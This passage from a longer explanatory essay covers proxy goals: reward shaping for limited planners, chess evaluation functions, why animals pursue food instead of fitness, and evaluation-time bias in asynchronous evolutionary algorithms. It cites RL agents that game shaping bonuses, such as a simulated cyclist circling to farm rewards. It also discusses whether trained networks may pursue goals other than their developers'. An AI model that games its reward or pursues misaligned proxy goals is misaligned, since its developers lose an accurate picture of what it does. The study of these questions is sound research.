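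On a slightly larger foraging grid, the planner with a substitute goal did better when each decision had to take less than about 0.22 milliseconds. With more time, the plain planner did better, and it behaved optimally when it planned 11 steps ahead. Bratman and colleagues also found such thresholds with other planning methods, at about 8 milliseconds on a bigger grid and about 4 milliseconds in a task where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger.

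In the taxi task, the agent chose among 36 simple internal rewards, such as one for reaching a particular square. It did well when it learned to choose a different reward for each situation, but badly when it had to use the same one throughout. Changing rewards in effect gave the agent subgoals that took much less planning than the whole journey. The version with subgoals also failed when the planner had to learn how the taxi world worked at the same time.

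The largest test used Othello, a board game with about 10²⁸ positions. The designer's reward depended only on the result of each game, with a draw worth half as much as a win and a loss worth nothing. The internal reward gave each square a weight and compared the weights of the squares each side held. Learning the weights nearly doubled the time per move at the most demanding settings. Even so, at equal time per move, agents that learned an internal reward scored higher than those that planned with the designer's reward alone. They played 30,000 games against one fixed opponent, so some of the learned weights may have suited only that opponent.

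In Othello, computing time was the scarce resource, and the substitute goal was worth the effort of finding it. Its weighted squares helped because they gave the planner useful information before the end of the game, not because they were faster to score. Counting the pieces shows who has won a finished game, but in the middle of a game that result is many moves away.

### Fast and slow evaluation in chess

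A chess program can easily check who has won once a game is over, but it can't follow every line of play to the end. Most programs instead look a limited number of moves ahead and then apply an *evaluation function*, which estimates each side's chances from the position on the board. Sorg notes that it may help to reward a chess-playing agent for taking the opponent's queen, even though its designer cares only about winning.

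The speed of a chess program's evaluation function determines how far ahead the program can look. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average. The standard method of pruning, which skips lines that can't affect the choice, can at best reduce the number the program must consider to about six per turn. A program that evaluates a million positions can then look between seven and eight turns ahead, counting each side's turn separately. If its evaluation function were a hundred times slower, it could look only about five turns ahead in the same time.

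Searching deeper can make up for a chess program's rough scoring function because many of the function's errors disappear within a few moves. Suppose the function only counts the value of the pieces. If the search stops just after the program's queen takes a defended pawn, the program appears to be a pawn ahead. One move deeper, the opponent takes the queen, and the same count shows the program far behind. A slower function might have recognised the danger without searching the extra move.

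Searching deeper does much less to correct errors that take a long time to show. If a king's weak position will lead to an attack twenty turns later, neither a five-turn nor a seven-turn search will reveal it, and the program has to rely on its evaluation function. Speed also has diminishing returns, much as extra candidates do in the best-of-n formula. With six moves to consider at each turn, an evaluation function that is twice as slow reduces the depth by only about 0.4 of a turn, so a modest improvement in accuracy could justify the delay. Speed matters more with heavier pruning. If only two moves per turn needed considering, a hundredfold difference in speed would change the depth by between six and seven turns instead of two or three.

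For decades the strongest chess programs relied on fast, hand-written evaluation functions. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, used a large neural network instead. It examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and beat it in a match. The match shows that a program can search much more slowly than its opponent and still win, but it doesn't isolate the value of a better evaluation function, because the two programs ran on very different hardware.

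In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. The network was small, and after each move the program recalculated only the parts that the move affected. It was slower than the old hand-written formula but evaluated positions much more accurately, and the program became considerably stronger. The developers removed the formula in 2023, and in 2024 added a second, smaller network for lopsided positions, where a rougher evaluation is enough.

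In chess, the time needed to evaluate a proxy clearly affects which proxy engine developers keep. They choose the balance of speed and accuracy that wins the most games, rather than the fastest function available, and they can test it by playing thousands of games. An evaluation function that was fast but misleading would lose games and be easy to reject.

### Substitutes that leave the best behaviour unchanged

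A badly chosen bonus can make an agent neglect its real task. Sorg recounts how researchers gave a simulated cyclist a small bonus for riding towards a goal, with no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles and collected the bonus on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every situation s a score φ(s), called its *potential*, and the agent receives an extra reward for moving from s to s′:

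extra reward = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose for simplicity that γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. The cyclist then gains 1 for each metre towards the goal and loses 1 for each metre away, so a full circle earns nothing. Over H steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

total extra reward = γᴴφ(final situation) − φ(starting situation)

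The starting term is the same for every route. The final term disappears if the designer gives the end of the task a potential of zero. In a task that never ends, it shrinks towards zero if γ is below 1. The bonus then adds the same amount for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any change other than this kind of bonus or a rescaling of the original reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

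For a planner that looks only H steps ahead, the final term remains and scores the last situation the planner reaches, as a chess evaluation function does. Sorg proves that using φ to evaluate the end of each planned path ranks the paths exactly as the potential-based bonus does, since the totals differ only by the constant starting term. An evaluation function can therefore change what a limited planner does without changing what an unlimited one would do.

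If the potential φ gave the true long-run value of every situation, a planner that considered every possibility within its limited horizon would choose as well as one with an unlimited horizon. But calculating those values usually means solving the original problem, so designers have to use estimates.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common learning methods, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting the learner with φ built into its first estimates of how good each situation is. The bonus therefore gives the agent a head start on the original goal, and experience can correct the estimates later.

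The guarantee applies to the best behaviour, which an agent with too little time, memory or foresight may never reach. Sorg shows that the most useful reward for such an agent sometimes falls outside the potential-based family. A planner that samples a few possible futures makes errors all along each path. An evaluation function, which scores the last situation on a path, can't correct errors that depend on how the agent got there. A more general reward can, and it led to better play than evaluation functions did in Sorg's tests on a marble maze and Othello.

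In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) widen the family by letting the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced so far, including what it has learned. They prove that a bonus of this kind never changes which learning procedure is best over a given range of tasks. For an agent learning a single task, they also require that the potential have an upper limit and never fall as training goes on. The bonus then eventually runs out, and the behaviour that maximises the combined reward comes arbitrarily close to the best behaviour under the original reward.

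Lidayan and colleagues tested this on a car that has to climb out of a valley. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first roll up the opposite slope to build speed. It loses 1 point per time step until it reaches the goal. When the car received a direct bonus for distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have ended the bonuses. An ordinary potential based on current distance removed that incentive but didn't help the car to learn, possibly because it lost the bonus whenever it rolled back. The researchers then based the potential on the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed to reduce the effect of lucky runs. The car explored further early on and learned to reach the goal sooner.

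The recency bonus in the worm experiments doesn't meet these conditions, since the bird can keep earning it for as long as it lives. A lasting bonus is useful here because each new worm appears somewhere else, and a bird that can't see or plan far enough to find it has to keep exploring. Sorg and colleagues point out that such an agent does best if it never settles into a fixed routine. If the worm stayed in one place, the bonus would be a flaw, because the bird would keep wandering off after finding it.

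## Why animals pursue food and comfort rather than fitness

Natural selection has also produced limited planners with substitute goals. Animals respond to hunger, pain, cold and possible mates. As far as anyone knows, no animal chooses a meal by estimating how many descendants the meal will lead to, although selection favoured appetite because of its effect on descendants. Biologists call that effect *fitness*, and usually count relatives' offspring too, since relatives share many of the same genes. Fitness is the target here, and food, warmth and mates are proxies for it.

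People understand how reproduction works, but often prefer other things to having children. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, cite the demographic transition, during which incomes rose and birth rates fell. If people valued everything else only as a means to having offspring, greater wealth should have led to larger families.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that it is a mistake to treat organisms as if they strive for fitness. Selection on earlier generations left mechanisms, such as a taste for sugar, that now produce behaviour in whatever conditions the organism meets. This behaviour promotes fitness only as far as those conditions resemble past ones. *Read the Sequences*, an online collection of essays, quotes their slogan that organisms are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers".

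A chess program does nothing but execute instructions, yet it maximises a score because it computes that score and uses it to compare moves. An animal does not compare its options by fitness in this way. If it did, it would lose interest in sugar once sugar stopped helping it to reproduce.

### Four explanations

Biologists and economists have offered several reasons why animals pursue proxies. More than one may be true.

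| Explanation | Why animals pursue proxies | Where proxies should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | Working out the effect on fitness takes too much time or energy | In urgent decisions, even when the animal has all the facts |
| Missing information | The animal doesn't know how its choices affect fitness, but inherited tastes can reflect this | Where the animal's own information is worst, however long it has to decide |
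| Late feedback | The effects on fitness come too late or too rarely to learn from | Where consequences are slow, rare or deadly |
| Difficult specification | Genes can't easily describe so abstract a goal | Where the senses can detect a simple cue |

The explanation that fitness takes too much computation to evaluate is the biological form of the pre-computation argument, which Hubinger and colleagues illustrated with the child who stubs a toe. Cosmides and Tooby (1994) make a related argument in *Origins of Domain Specificity* that a mind with no built-in guidance would run out of time because it would have to evaluate every course of action it could define. With ten options at each of ten steps, it would have to evaluate ten billion sequences.

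That argument concerns the number of candidate sequences, not how much computation it takes to evaluate each one. An animal that wanted only a full stomach would face the same ten billion sequences if its food were ten steps away. A nearer goal helps mainly because it needs a shorter plan, much as the recency bonus helped the bird that couldn't plan far enough ahead to reach the worm.

### How missing information produces a taste for food

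Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) show in *Information, evolution and utility* that selection can favour proxy goals even when computation uses no resources. In their model, an animal makes one decision in its life, such as whether to take some food that a rival is guarding. It succeeds with probability p if it accepts the option and q if it rejects it, where success can mean surviving long enough to reproduce.

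The animal should accept whenever p is greater than q, but it observes only a noisy signal of each, sₚ and s_q. It converts both signals into estimates with the same rule, φ, even if one signal is much more reliable than the other. It can't adjust for the difference because it wasn't born knowing how reliable each signal is.

Success gives the animal a utility of 1 and failure gives it 0. Accepting also gives it a utility of y, whatever happens afterwards, so y is its taste for food. It accepts if

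y + φ(sₚ) − φ(s_q) > 0

Animals differ in y, and selection favours the value that leads to the most successes. An animal with y = 0 cares only about success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y satisfies

expected value of (p − q), given that φ(sₚ) − φ(s_q) = −y, is 0

The condition describes an animal that is exactly undecided between accepting and rejecting. If accepting would be better on average at that point, a slightly stronger taste for food would increase the animal's chance of success, and if rejecting would be better, a slightly weaker taste would.

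In one of the paper's examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal observes it exactly. The true value of q is always one third, but the animal's signal of q is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the true value. If the animal treats both signals as accurate and has no taste for food, it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The best taste, y = 1/3, raises this to about 52.5 per cent. An animal that knew q would succeed about 55.6 per cent of the time, so the taste makes up a little under half of the loss from not knowing q.

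The animal does the same subtraction with or without a taste for food, so the taste saves no computation. It helps because the animal's signals make going without food look safer than it is. The average estimate is one half, while the true value is one third. The taste corrects this error, although the animal never learns that the error exists.

Samuelson and Swinkels justify the single rule φ partly by the demands of extra brainpower, since human brains use a lot of energy and babies' large heads make birth dangerous. They put more weight on the difficulty of building knowledge into a brain through mutation and selection. A small mutation can slightly increase an animal's taste for carrots, but a brain born with an understanding of vitamin A would need a great many changes. They estimate that a couple of dozen pages could describe basic grammar, which people do seem partly born with, while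 current knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands.

The model also predicts how strong a taste should be. If the true advantage of accepting is, on average, b times the animal's estimate, plus a, then the best taste is a/b. When a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the best taste is 0.2. If the animal's estimates are much less informative, so that b is 0.05, the best taste is 2. The estimate is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't be lower than -1, and an animal with a taste of 2 accepts regardless of its estimate. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this to blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds and rarely have a good reason to avoid.

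An animal's desire for food may also depend on whether the food is within reach. An ancestral hunter could judge from experience whether a hunt was dangerous, but could tell little from years of plenty about whether a famine was coming. Hunters would therefore have benefited from trusting their own judgement about whether to hunt, but not about whether to leave a steak uneaten. Selection could achieve this by making it unpleasant to leave food that one can see and smell. On this account, cashews are harder to resist on the table than in the pantry because ancestral experience was a poor guide to future famine. The explanation that tastes save computation does not obviously account for this difference.

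Rayo and Robson make the balance between inherited and personal information explicit. Suppose that x is the animal's action, s is the action that ancestral experience recommends, and λ is the share of the total precision that comes from ancestral experience. In their simplest case, an ideal utility function is

U = fitness − (λ / (1 − λ)) · (x − s)²

The penalty for departing from s has a weight of 1 when both sources are equally precise, and 9 when ancestral experience is nine times as precise. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because the hiker meets many more of them. The hiker rarely has a good reason to approach a bear, but whether to cross a river depends on local conditions that the hiker can see. This is an anecdote rather than a test, but it shows what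 kind of evidence would support the theory.

In both models, the animals still value success or fitness directly, and their tastes are added to that goal. Missing information therefore explains why a creature would have proxy goals, but not why it would lack the original target. The pre-computation argument also left this unexplained.

### Too few offspring to learn from

An animal that valued only offspring would have to learn which choices produce them, and it would have very few results to learn from. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives an example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3, option B produces two with probability 1/3, and each otherwise produces one. An animal that tries each option once and commits to the one that produced more, choosing at random after a tie, commits to the worse option a third of the time.

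An animal born with a preference for A would have about 1.67 offspring on average, compared with 1.56 for one that experiments. With this 7 per cent advantage per generation, the ratio of the first type to the second would grow about 31-fold in 50 generations. Selection can act on differences too small for any one animal to notice because it depends on the results of many lives.

An animal gets far more feedback on finding food than on producing offspring. Using an earlier model, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) found that individuals with a suitable inherited utility function can adapt rapidly to odds they have never met. Selection sets how much each outcome is worth, and the individual learns how to get the outcomes worth more.

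Some effects on fitness are impossible to learn in one lifetime. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of how much to help a relative. Selection favours a sister who helps her full brother when it costs her less than half of what he gains, because full siblings share half their genes by descent. She cannot tell from anything she sees afterwards whether she gave too much. Her family's advice would also mislead her, because selection favours a brother who asks for help whenever it costs her less than twice what he gains, and a mother who urges it whenever it costs the sister less than he gains.

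Late feedback can explain why animals might lack a desire for fitness itself, which missing information cannot. If an animal can hardly ever tell whether it has increased its fitness, a direct desire for fitness can do little to guide its learning. However, Cosmides and Tooby argue against the view that minds are made only of general-purpose machinery. Their argument leaves open how many inherited tastes an animal needs, and whether a few drives and a good learning system would be enough.

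### What thinking costs an animal

These models assume that animals weigh utilities, which animals may not be able to do. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson neglects other evolutionary ideas. One idea Vromen considers is that people use "fast and frugal" heuristics, simple rules that need little information.

Some ants appear to use such a rule when choosing a new home. A colony of *Temnothorax albipennis* lives in a flat rock crevice, and its scouts have to judge whether a crevice is large enough. Plus Magazine's *Number crunching ants* compares this to measuring the floor of a dark, uneven cave without a tape measure. Mallon and Franks (2000), in *Ants estimate area using Buffon's needle*, found that a scout leaves its own trail on its first visit and always returns at least once before starting a move. In their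 experiments, scouts judged area by how often their later path crossed the earlier one.

The geometry comes from an eighteenth-century puzzle about how often a dropped needle lands across the lines on a floor. If a scout walks distances L₁ and L₂ on its two visits and its paths cross N times, then

area ≈ 2 · L₁ · L₂ / (π · N)

Two walks of 50 centimetres would cross about 200 times in a crevice of 8 square centimetres and about 100 times in one of 16. If a scout walks roughly the same distance each time, it can tell which crevice is larger without a formula, because fewer crossings mean more room.

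The ants' rule needs very little brain and approximates floor area, the quantity the colony needs, much as a fast crash model approximates a slow one. It doesn't show that selection rejected a more accurate method because it needed more brain, since ants with such a method may never have existed.

Fruit flies provide more direct evidence that learning has biological drawbacks. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred flies for their ability to remember which of two foods had been bitter. Larvae from the improved lines competed less well with other larvae when food was scarce, although the competition didn't test their learning. Mery and Kawecki later found that flies trained in a way that produces long-term memory died sooner than others when deprived of food and water. These drawbacks could help explain why animals inherit simple responses. But the flies were learning about food, and nobody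 has measured what drawbacks learning about fitness would have for a fly.

The clearest case of computing time affecting behaviour comes from research on habits. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food can act on a stored value, which is immediate but may be out of date, or think through what the lever will bring, which takes time. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) proposed that the rat deliberates about an action only if

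expected gain from knowing the action's exact value > average reward rate × time needed to deliberate

Thinking is worthwhile for a rat when the expected gain from knowing an action's exact value exceeds the reward it would miss while thinking. This expected gain resembles expected improvement in Bayesian optimisation. Suppose a rat's stored values are 5 for a lever and 4 for a chain, and its uncertainty about the chain has a standard deviation of 2. Knowing the chain's exact value would then raise its expected reward by about 0.4. If rewards arrive at 0.5 a second and deliberation takes half a second, the rat would miss only 0.25 while thinking, so deliberation is worthwhile. After long training, the standard deviation might fall to 0.5. Knowing the exact value would then add only about 0.004, so the rat would pull the lever out of habit.

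The model explains why heavily trained rats often keep pressing a lever for food after researchers have made the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness, while moderately trained rats press less. In the model, the heavily trained rat keeps pressing because checking whether it still wants the food is no longer worth the time. This is similar to the pre-computation argument, except that the stored value is an outdated estimate of reward, which further experience can correct. The model takes the rat's interest in food as given, so it can't explain why the rat seeks food instead of fitness.

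### When the cue and the target come apart

An inherited response can fail when a cue becomes stronger than it ever was before. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that a thin red rod with white bands attracted more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an object a *supernormal stimulus*. The chicks' preference for the rod is an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because no ancestral parent had a bill like the rod, so selection could not have corrected the response.

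In an *evolutionary trap*, a change in the environment makes a formerly reliable cue lead animals to a harmful choice. Mayflies find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects. Dark asphalt can polarise light even more strongly, so mayflies lay their eggs on roads, where the eggs dry out. Before there were roads, polarised light must have been a very reliable sign of water.

All four explanations predict failures like these, so traps give little reason to prefer one explanation over another. They do show that the cue guides the behaviour, since a mayfly that compared sites by fitness would avoid the road. More time wouldn't help the mayfly. People who use contraception have the time and information to see its effect on their fertility, and most use it for that effect.

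Selection can eventually remove a trap. Mayflies that avoid asphalt leave more descendants, so if avoidance is partly genetic, it will become more common at a rate described by the breeder's equation. Until then, mayflies will keep inheriting a response suited to an environment without roads.

### What evolution can show about trained networks

Researchers who worry about inner optimisers often cite human evolution, because selection for fitness produced creatures that want other things. One objection is that natural selection has no target. Tooby and Cosmides warn that evolution's "goal" is a metaphor that people easily mistake for a fact. Nobody intended mayflies to multiply, so a mayfly on a road does not defeat anyone's intention, whereas a developer does intend something when training a network.

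The pre-computation argument holds despite this objection, because natural selection keeps organisms according to their results whether or not anyone intends the outcome. But the objection does mean that we should describe the human case as a mismatch between what selection favoured and what people want, not as a failure to follow instructions.

A second, stronger objection is that natural selection changes genes, while most of what a brain knows comes from learning. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits and an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify each connection. They can set up senses, drives and rules for learning. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a network's weights directly throughout training. Some AI researchers therefore compare natural selection to a developer's choice of architecture and reward, and training to learning within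 a lifetime. On that view, the fact that people don't pursue fitness is weak evidence of what a trained network will pursue.

The four explanations apply to neural networks to different degrees. Late feedback is a much smaller problem for a network that receives a score after every task. A language model's training data can also describe its developers' aims, whereas early humans had no way to learn about genetics, so missing information and difficult specification may matter less too. The amount of computation required could limit a network just as it does an animal, but there is less biological evidence that this kept fitness out of animals' goals than there is for the other three explanations.

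Defenders of the comparison can reply that the human case was only meant to show that a process can select very effectively by results without producing a creature that wants those results. The second objection also doesn't apply to the habit experiments, because the rats acquired their outdated values by learning within a lifetime. Feedback in AI development can still come late when developers care about effects that take years to appear and have to train on something they can score today.

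The human case is narrow even as a demonstration that an animal can pursue fitness. Mayflies and gulls could not have adopted fitness as a goal, because they have no concept of it. Humans are the only species known to understand reproduction well enough to pursue it deliberately, and they acquired that understanding long after selection had shaped their appetites.

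## Fast-scoring candidates and approximate scores in evolutionary computation

An *evolutionary algorithm* imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of some of them, scores the copies and replaces worse candidates with good copies. Many also use *crossover*, which combines parts of two existing candidates into a new one. Scoring one candidate may require running a long simulation or training a neural network, so engineers usually spread the work over many processors.

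A *synchronous* algorithm scores a whole generation before it breeds the next. With ten processors, if nine candidates take a minute each and the tenth takes an hour, nine processors sit idle for 59 minutes. An *asynchronous* algorithm avoids this by giving each processor a new candidate as soon as it finishes its last. In the common *steady-state* form, the algorithm immediately compares each newly scored candidate with a random member of the population and replaces that member if the new candidate scores better. It then breeds one new candidate for the free processor.

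Asynchronous algorithms waste less time, but they change which candidates breed, because a candidate normally can't become a parent until it has a score. Suppose two candidates are equally good and better than the rest of the population, but one takes a minute to score and the other takes ten, and their offspring take about as long as they do. The quick candidate joins the population after one minute and may have nine generations of descendants by the time the slow one gets its score. The slow candidate can't replace any descendants that match its score, because the algorithm accepts only improvements.

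Candidates that are quick to score can fill most of the population even before breeding starts. Suppose an algorithm uses ten processors to score random candidates until ten have finished and filled the population. Half of the candidates take one minute to score and half take ten. About five quick candidates finish in the first minute, and the algorithm starts scoring five more random ones, of which two or three are quick. After four minutes, on average, quick candidates fill more than nine of the ten places, and more than nine of the ten processors are still scoring slow ones.

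*Evaluation-time bias* is this tendency for quick candidates to become more common in the population than their scores explain. The bias acts on candidates rather than objectives, because the algorithm scores every candidate on the same objective. It would favour objectives that are quick to evaluate only if each candidate had its own objective and took longer to test when that objective took longer to evaluate. For example, suppose an asynchronous algorithm bred the door-seekers and red-seekers from the maze example, and tested each on the same set of mazes with no time limit. The red-seekers would finish their tests sooner, so they could leave more descendants even if both types scored equally well. Gradient descent doesn't have this bias, because it adjusts one network instead of breeding from whichever candidates finish first.

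### Two basins and ten processors

Eric Scott and Kenneth De Jong measured the bias in 2015 with simulated processors and artificial evaluation times. In *Evaluation Time Bias in Asynchronous Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025), Karns and Desell rebuilt the experiment from the published description because the original paper came without code. They ran each condition a million times, compared with 5,000 in the original.

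The candidates are points on a landscape with two basins, A and B, where lower points are better. Each run used a population of ten, ten simulated processors and 1,000 steps of evolution. The table shows how often the best candidate ended up nearer the bottom of A than the bottom of B.

| Evaluation time | Runs ending in A, equal basins | Runs ending in A, B 1.5 times as deep |
|---|---|---|
| A slow, B quick | 26% | 18% |
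| Same everywhere | 50% | 39% |
| Shorter for better candidates in both basins | 50% | 39% |
| A quick, B slow | 74% | 64% |

When B is deeper, A is the wrong answer, but the algorithm still ends there in 39 per cent of runs when all candidates take equally long to evaluate. Differences in evaluation time therefore do not cause all of its errors. The figure rises to 64 per cent when A is quick to evaluate and B is slow, and falls to 18 per cent when A is slow and B is quick. A bias towards quick candidates can thus help or harm, depending on where the best solution lies.

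Evaluation times differed greatly, and the population was very small. Under the formula that Karns and Desell used, a candidate at the bottom of B takes six times as long to evaluate as one at the bottom of A when B is the deeper, slower basin. With equal basins, the time falls almost to zero at the bottom of the quick one. These results show that the bias can change the outcome of a search, but not how much it matters in ordinary use.

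Karns and Desell found that the size of the bias also depended on crossover and on how widely the first candidates were scattered, two details to which the original paper had given little weight. Crossover made the bias stronger. With equal basins, a wider scatter weakened the bias, much more so without crossover. With a deeper B, however, a wider scatter could make the bias worse, and starting every candidate from the same point midway between the basins reduced it.

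### Does speed help when every score is the same?

Researchers can test whether speed alone gives candidates an advantage by giving every candidate the same score. Two papers give conflicting accounts of what Scott and De Jong found on such a flat landscape. Guijt, Alderliesten and colleagues (2023) say in *The Impact of Asynchrony on Parallel Model-Based EAs* that the population became biased towards both short and long evaluation times. Scott, Coletti and colleagues say in *Avoiding Excess Computation in Asynchronous Evolutionary Algorithms* that the earlier work found no evidence of bias.

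The two accounts appear to describe different experiments. In one, each candidate was a single number that set how long it took to evaluate, and the algorithm accepted every new candidate. Scott and De Jong found no bias in that experiment. In the other, two numbers placed each candidate on a map with one region that was quick to evaluate and one that was slow. After 100 steps, candidates from 5,000 runs had gathered around both regions.

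Karns and Desell could not reproduce the gathering of candidates around both the fast and slow regions. Their candidates stayed scattered around the starting point because their algorithm accepted a new candidate only if it scored better than its opponent, which never happens on a flat landscape, where all candidates score the same. Their result doesn't show whether the original pattern was real, and the pattern remains unexplained. Even if it is real, it would not show a preference for speed, because candidates gathered equally around the slow region.

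When all scores are equal and the algorithm accepts every candidate, there should be no lasting bias. A slow candidate occupies its processor for longer, but it still joins the population eventually, so once the run has settled down, each type joins about as often as the algorithm breeds it. Delay matters when a family is growing because its members score better than the rest. In that case, a family that breeds sooner grows faster. This fits Scott and De Jong's later conclusion, as summarised by Scott and colleagues, that the bias comes from an interaction between differences in score and differences in evaluation time. Scott and colleagues add that the bias is sometimes strongest while the first population is being filled.

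### How much larger a population the bias requires

Guijt and colleagues measured the harm by finding the smallest population that could reliably reach a target score. A larger population takes longer to fill with one kind of candidate, so an algorithm more affected by the bias should need a larger population.

One test problem has 40 binary variables, and the score is the sum of contributions from overlapping groups of five neighbouring variables. The evaluation time depends on how many variables match the best solution. At the two extremes, the best solution takes either a hundredth as long or a hundred times as long to score as its opposite, in which every variable has the other value.

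The table gives the median population size needed. The first three columns of figures are for crossover that exchanges whole groups of variables between parents. The fourth is for two-point crossover, which exchanges one continuous stretch of variables and suits this problem better because neighbouring variables interact.

| Time to score the best solution, compared with its opposite | Synchronous, steady-state | Asynchronous, steady-state | Asynchronous, generational | Asynchronous, steady-state, two-point crossover | Asynchronous GOMEA |
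|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 11,516 | 968 | 1,578 | 120 | 40 |
| Equal | 9,540 | 23,488 | 3,442 | 178 | 48 |
| 10 times | 10,848 | 57,344 | 5,046 | 228 | 40 |
| 100 times | 10,848 | Failed | 4,096 | 218 | 40 |

When the best solution took ten times as long to evaluate as its opposite, the asynchronous steady-state algorithm needed a population about 59 times as large as when the best solution took a hundredth as long. When it took a hundred times as long, the algorithm usually failed within the time allowed. Even when every candidate took equally long, the algorithm needed more than twice the population that the synchronous algorithm needed, so differences in evaluation time were not its only problem.

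With two-point crossover, the same algorithm never needed more than 228 candidates. Guijt and colleagues conclude that evaluation time causes severe problems mainly when the algorithm is already poor at combining good solutions. The generational version was also less affected, because it collects a batch of scored candidates before choosing which to keep, so a quick candidate can't start breeding as soon as it is scored.

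GOMEA, the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm, learns which variables belong together and changes them as a group. It compares each altered candidate only with the version it came from. The two usually take about the same time to score, so a quick candidate gains little by finishing before unrelated ones. The population size GOMEA needed showed only one statistically significant change, from 44 to 52, across all the time settings and both artificial problems.

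Guijt and colleagues then tested the algorithms on *neural architecture search*, the automated search for good network designs. They used NASBench 301, a benchmark that predicts each network's accuracy and training time, to measure how long each algorithm would take on 64 processors to find a network with about 95.3 per cent accuracy. More accurate networks generally took longer to train, which should have put asynchronous algorithms at a disadvantage.

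With uniform crossover, which picks each variable separately from one of the two parents, the steady-state algorithm took about 11 days of simulated time when asynchronous and 16 when synchronous. The generational algorithm took nearly 18 days when asynchronous and 11 when synchronous. Asynchrony therefore did no consistent harm. Guijt and colleagues point out that the correlation between accuracy and training time weakens among the better networks and eventually becomes slightly negative. Once the search had found fairly good networks, favouring those that trained quickly may have helped it find better ones.

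Scott's doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing Evolutionary Algorithm Performance with Knowledge Transfer and Asynchronous Parallelism* (2022), concludes that evaluation-time bias is less severe than many practitioners have assumed. The results on architecture search are consistent with this, but the failures on the artificial problem are exceptions.

### Giving slow candidates a chance

Karns and Desell compared three remedies on the two-basin landscape, including Tomohiro Harada's method and SWEET ("selection while evaluating"). Harada's method counts how often each candidate has been a parent, gives each child the average of its parents' counts, and breeds from the candidates with the lowest counts. This stops a fast-scoring family from breeding repeatedly while others wait. SWEET allows candidates to become parents before they are scored. A steady-state algorithm that picks parents at random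 needs little change to use SWEET, because it uses scores only to decide which candidates survive.

Karns and Desell's own remedy changes only the start of the run. The algorithm scores every candidate in one random set before it starts breeding. The table shows how often each version ended in basin A when B was 1.5 times as deep.

| Remedy | A slow, B quick | Same time everywhere | A quick, B slow |
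|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 39% | 64% |
| Score the whole first population | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| SWEET | 34% | 40% | 45% |
| Harada's counter | 34% | 39% | 45% |

Without a remedy, changing which basin is quick to evaluate moves the result by 46 percentage points. Scoring the whole first population cuts this to 17 points, and each of the other methods cuts it to 11. Since changing the start of the run removes more than half of the effect, much of the bias on this landscape probably arises before any breeding.

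Scott and colleagues tested SWEET with one good, slow candidate among 49 poor ones that took a hundredth as long to score. The algorithm copied candidates without altering them. SWEET reduced the median time for the good type to take over the population from 621.5 to 505.5 units, with most of the benefit early in the run. They then evolved small neural networks to drive a simulated racing car. They found no significant difference in ten runs of each version, although SWEET should have helped because better drivers travel further before they crash and so take longer to test. Later tests on a wider range of problems were more favourable to SWEET where better candidates took longer to score.

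Some engineers want a bias towards candidates that are quick to evaluate. Programs bred by an evolutionary algorithm often grow longer without getting better, so designers may add a penalty for length. Martin (2015), in *Asynchronous Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms*, instead uses evaluation-time bias to favour the more efficient of two equally good solutions. Because this bias penalises running time rather than length, it works only if the designers want programs that finish quickly.

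The remedies helped less in a more complicated search. In *Repopulation Frequency as a Driving Factor in Bias Correction*, Singh, Lyu and Desell evolved networks to predict readings from aircraft, a coal-fired power plant and wind turbines. Their algorithm kept ten separate populations, called islands, of ten networks each. Some versions regularly emptied the island whose best network performed worst and refilled it with altered copies of the leading island's best network.

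Without this *repopulation*, SWEET and a version of Harada's method did not significantly reduce prediction error, either separately or together. Repopulating after every 50 networks, with no other remedy, reduced the error by 23 per cent on the coal data, about 6 per cent on the aircraft data (not statistically significant) and only 1 per cent on the wind data. Adding Harada's method increased the reduction on the aircraft data to 13 per cent.

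Frequent repopulation also produced much larger networks, raising the average number of connections on the coal data from 59 to 143. Singh and colleagues argue that the leading islands hold larger networks, which evaluation-time bias would otherwise keep from spreading, and that repopulation copies them. That is plausible, but every version in the study was asynchronous, so there was no search without this bias for comparison. Repopulation may instead have helped by moving effort from poor islands to good ones.

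### When the search replaces the score

Evaluation-time bias can arise even when the algorithm gives every candidate its true score. If computing true scores takes too long, engineers can approximate them with a surrogate, as they do for crash tests and bridge decks. This changes the objective, and the search may find candidates that score well only on the surrogate.

Suppose an engineer has simulated designs with a depth of 0, 1 and 2 metres and obtained scores of 0, 2 and 3.5. The parabola through these points is

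predicted score = 2.25x − 0.25x²

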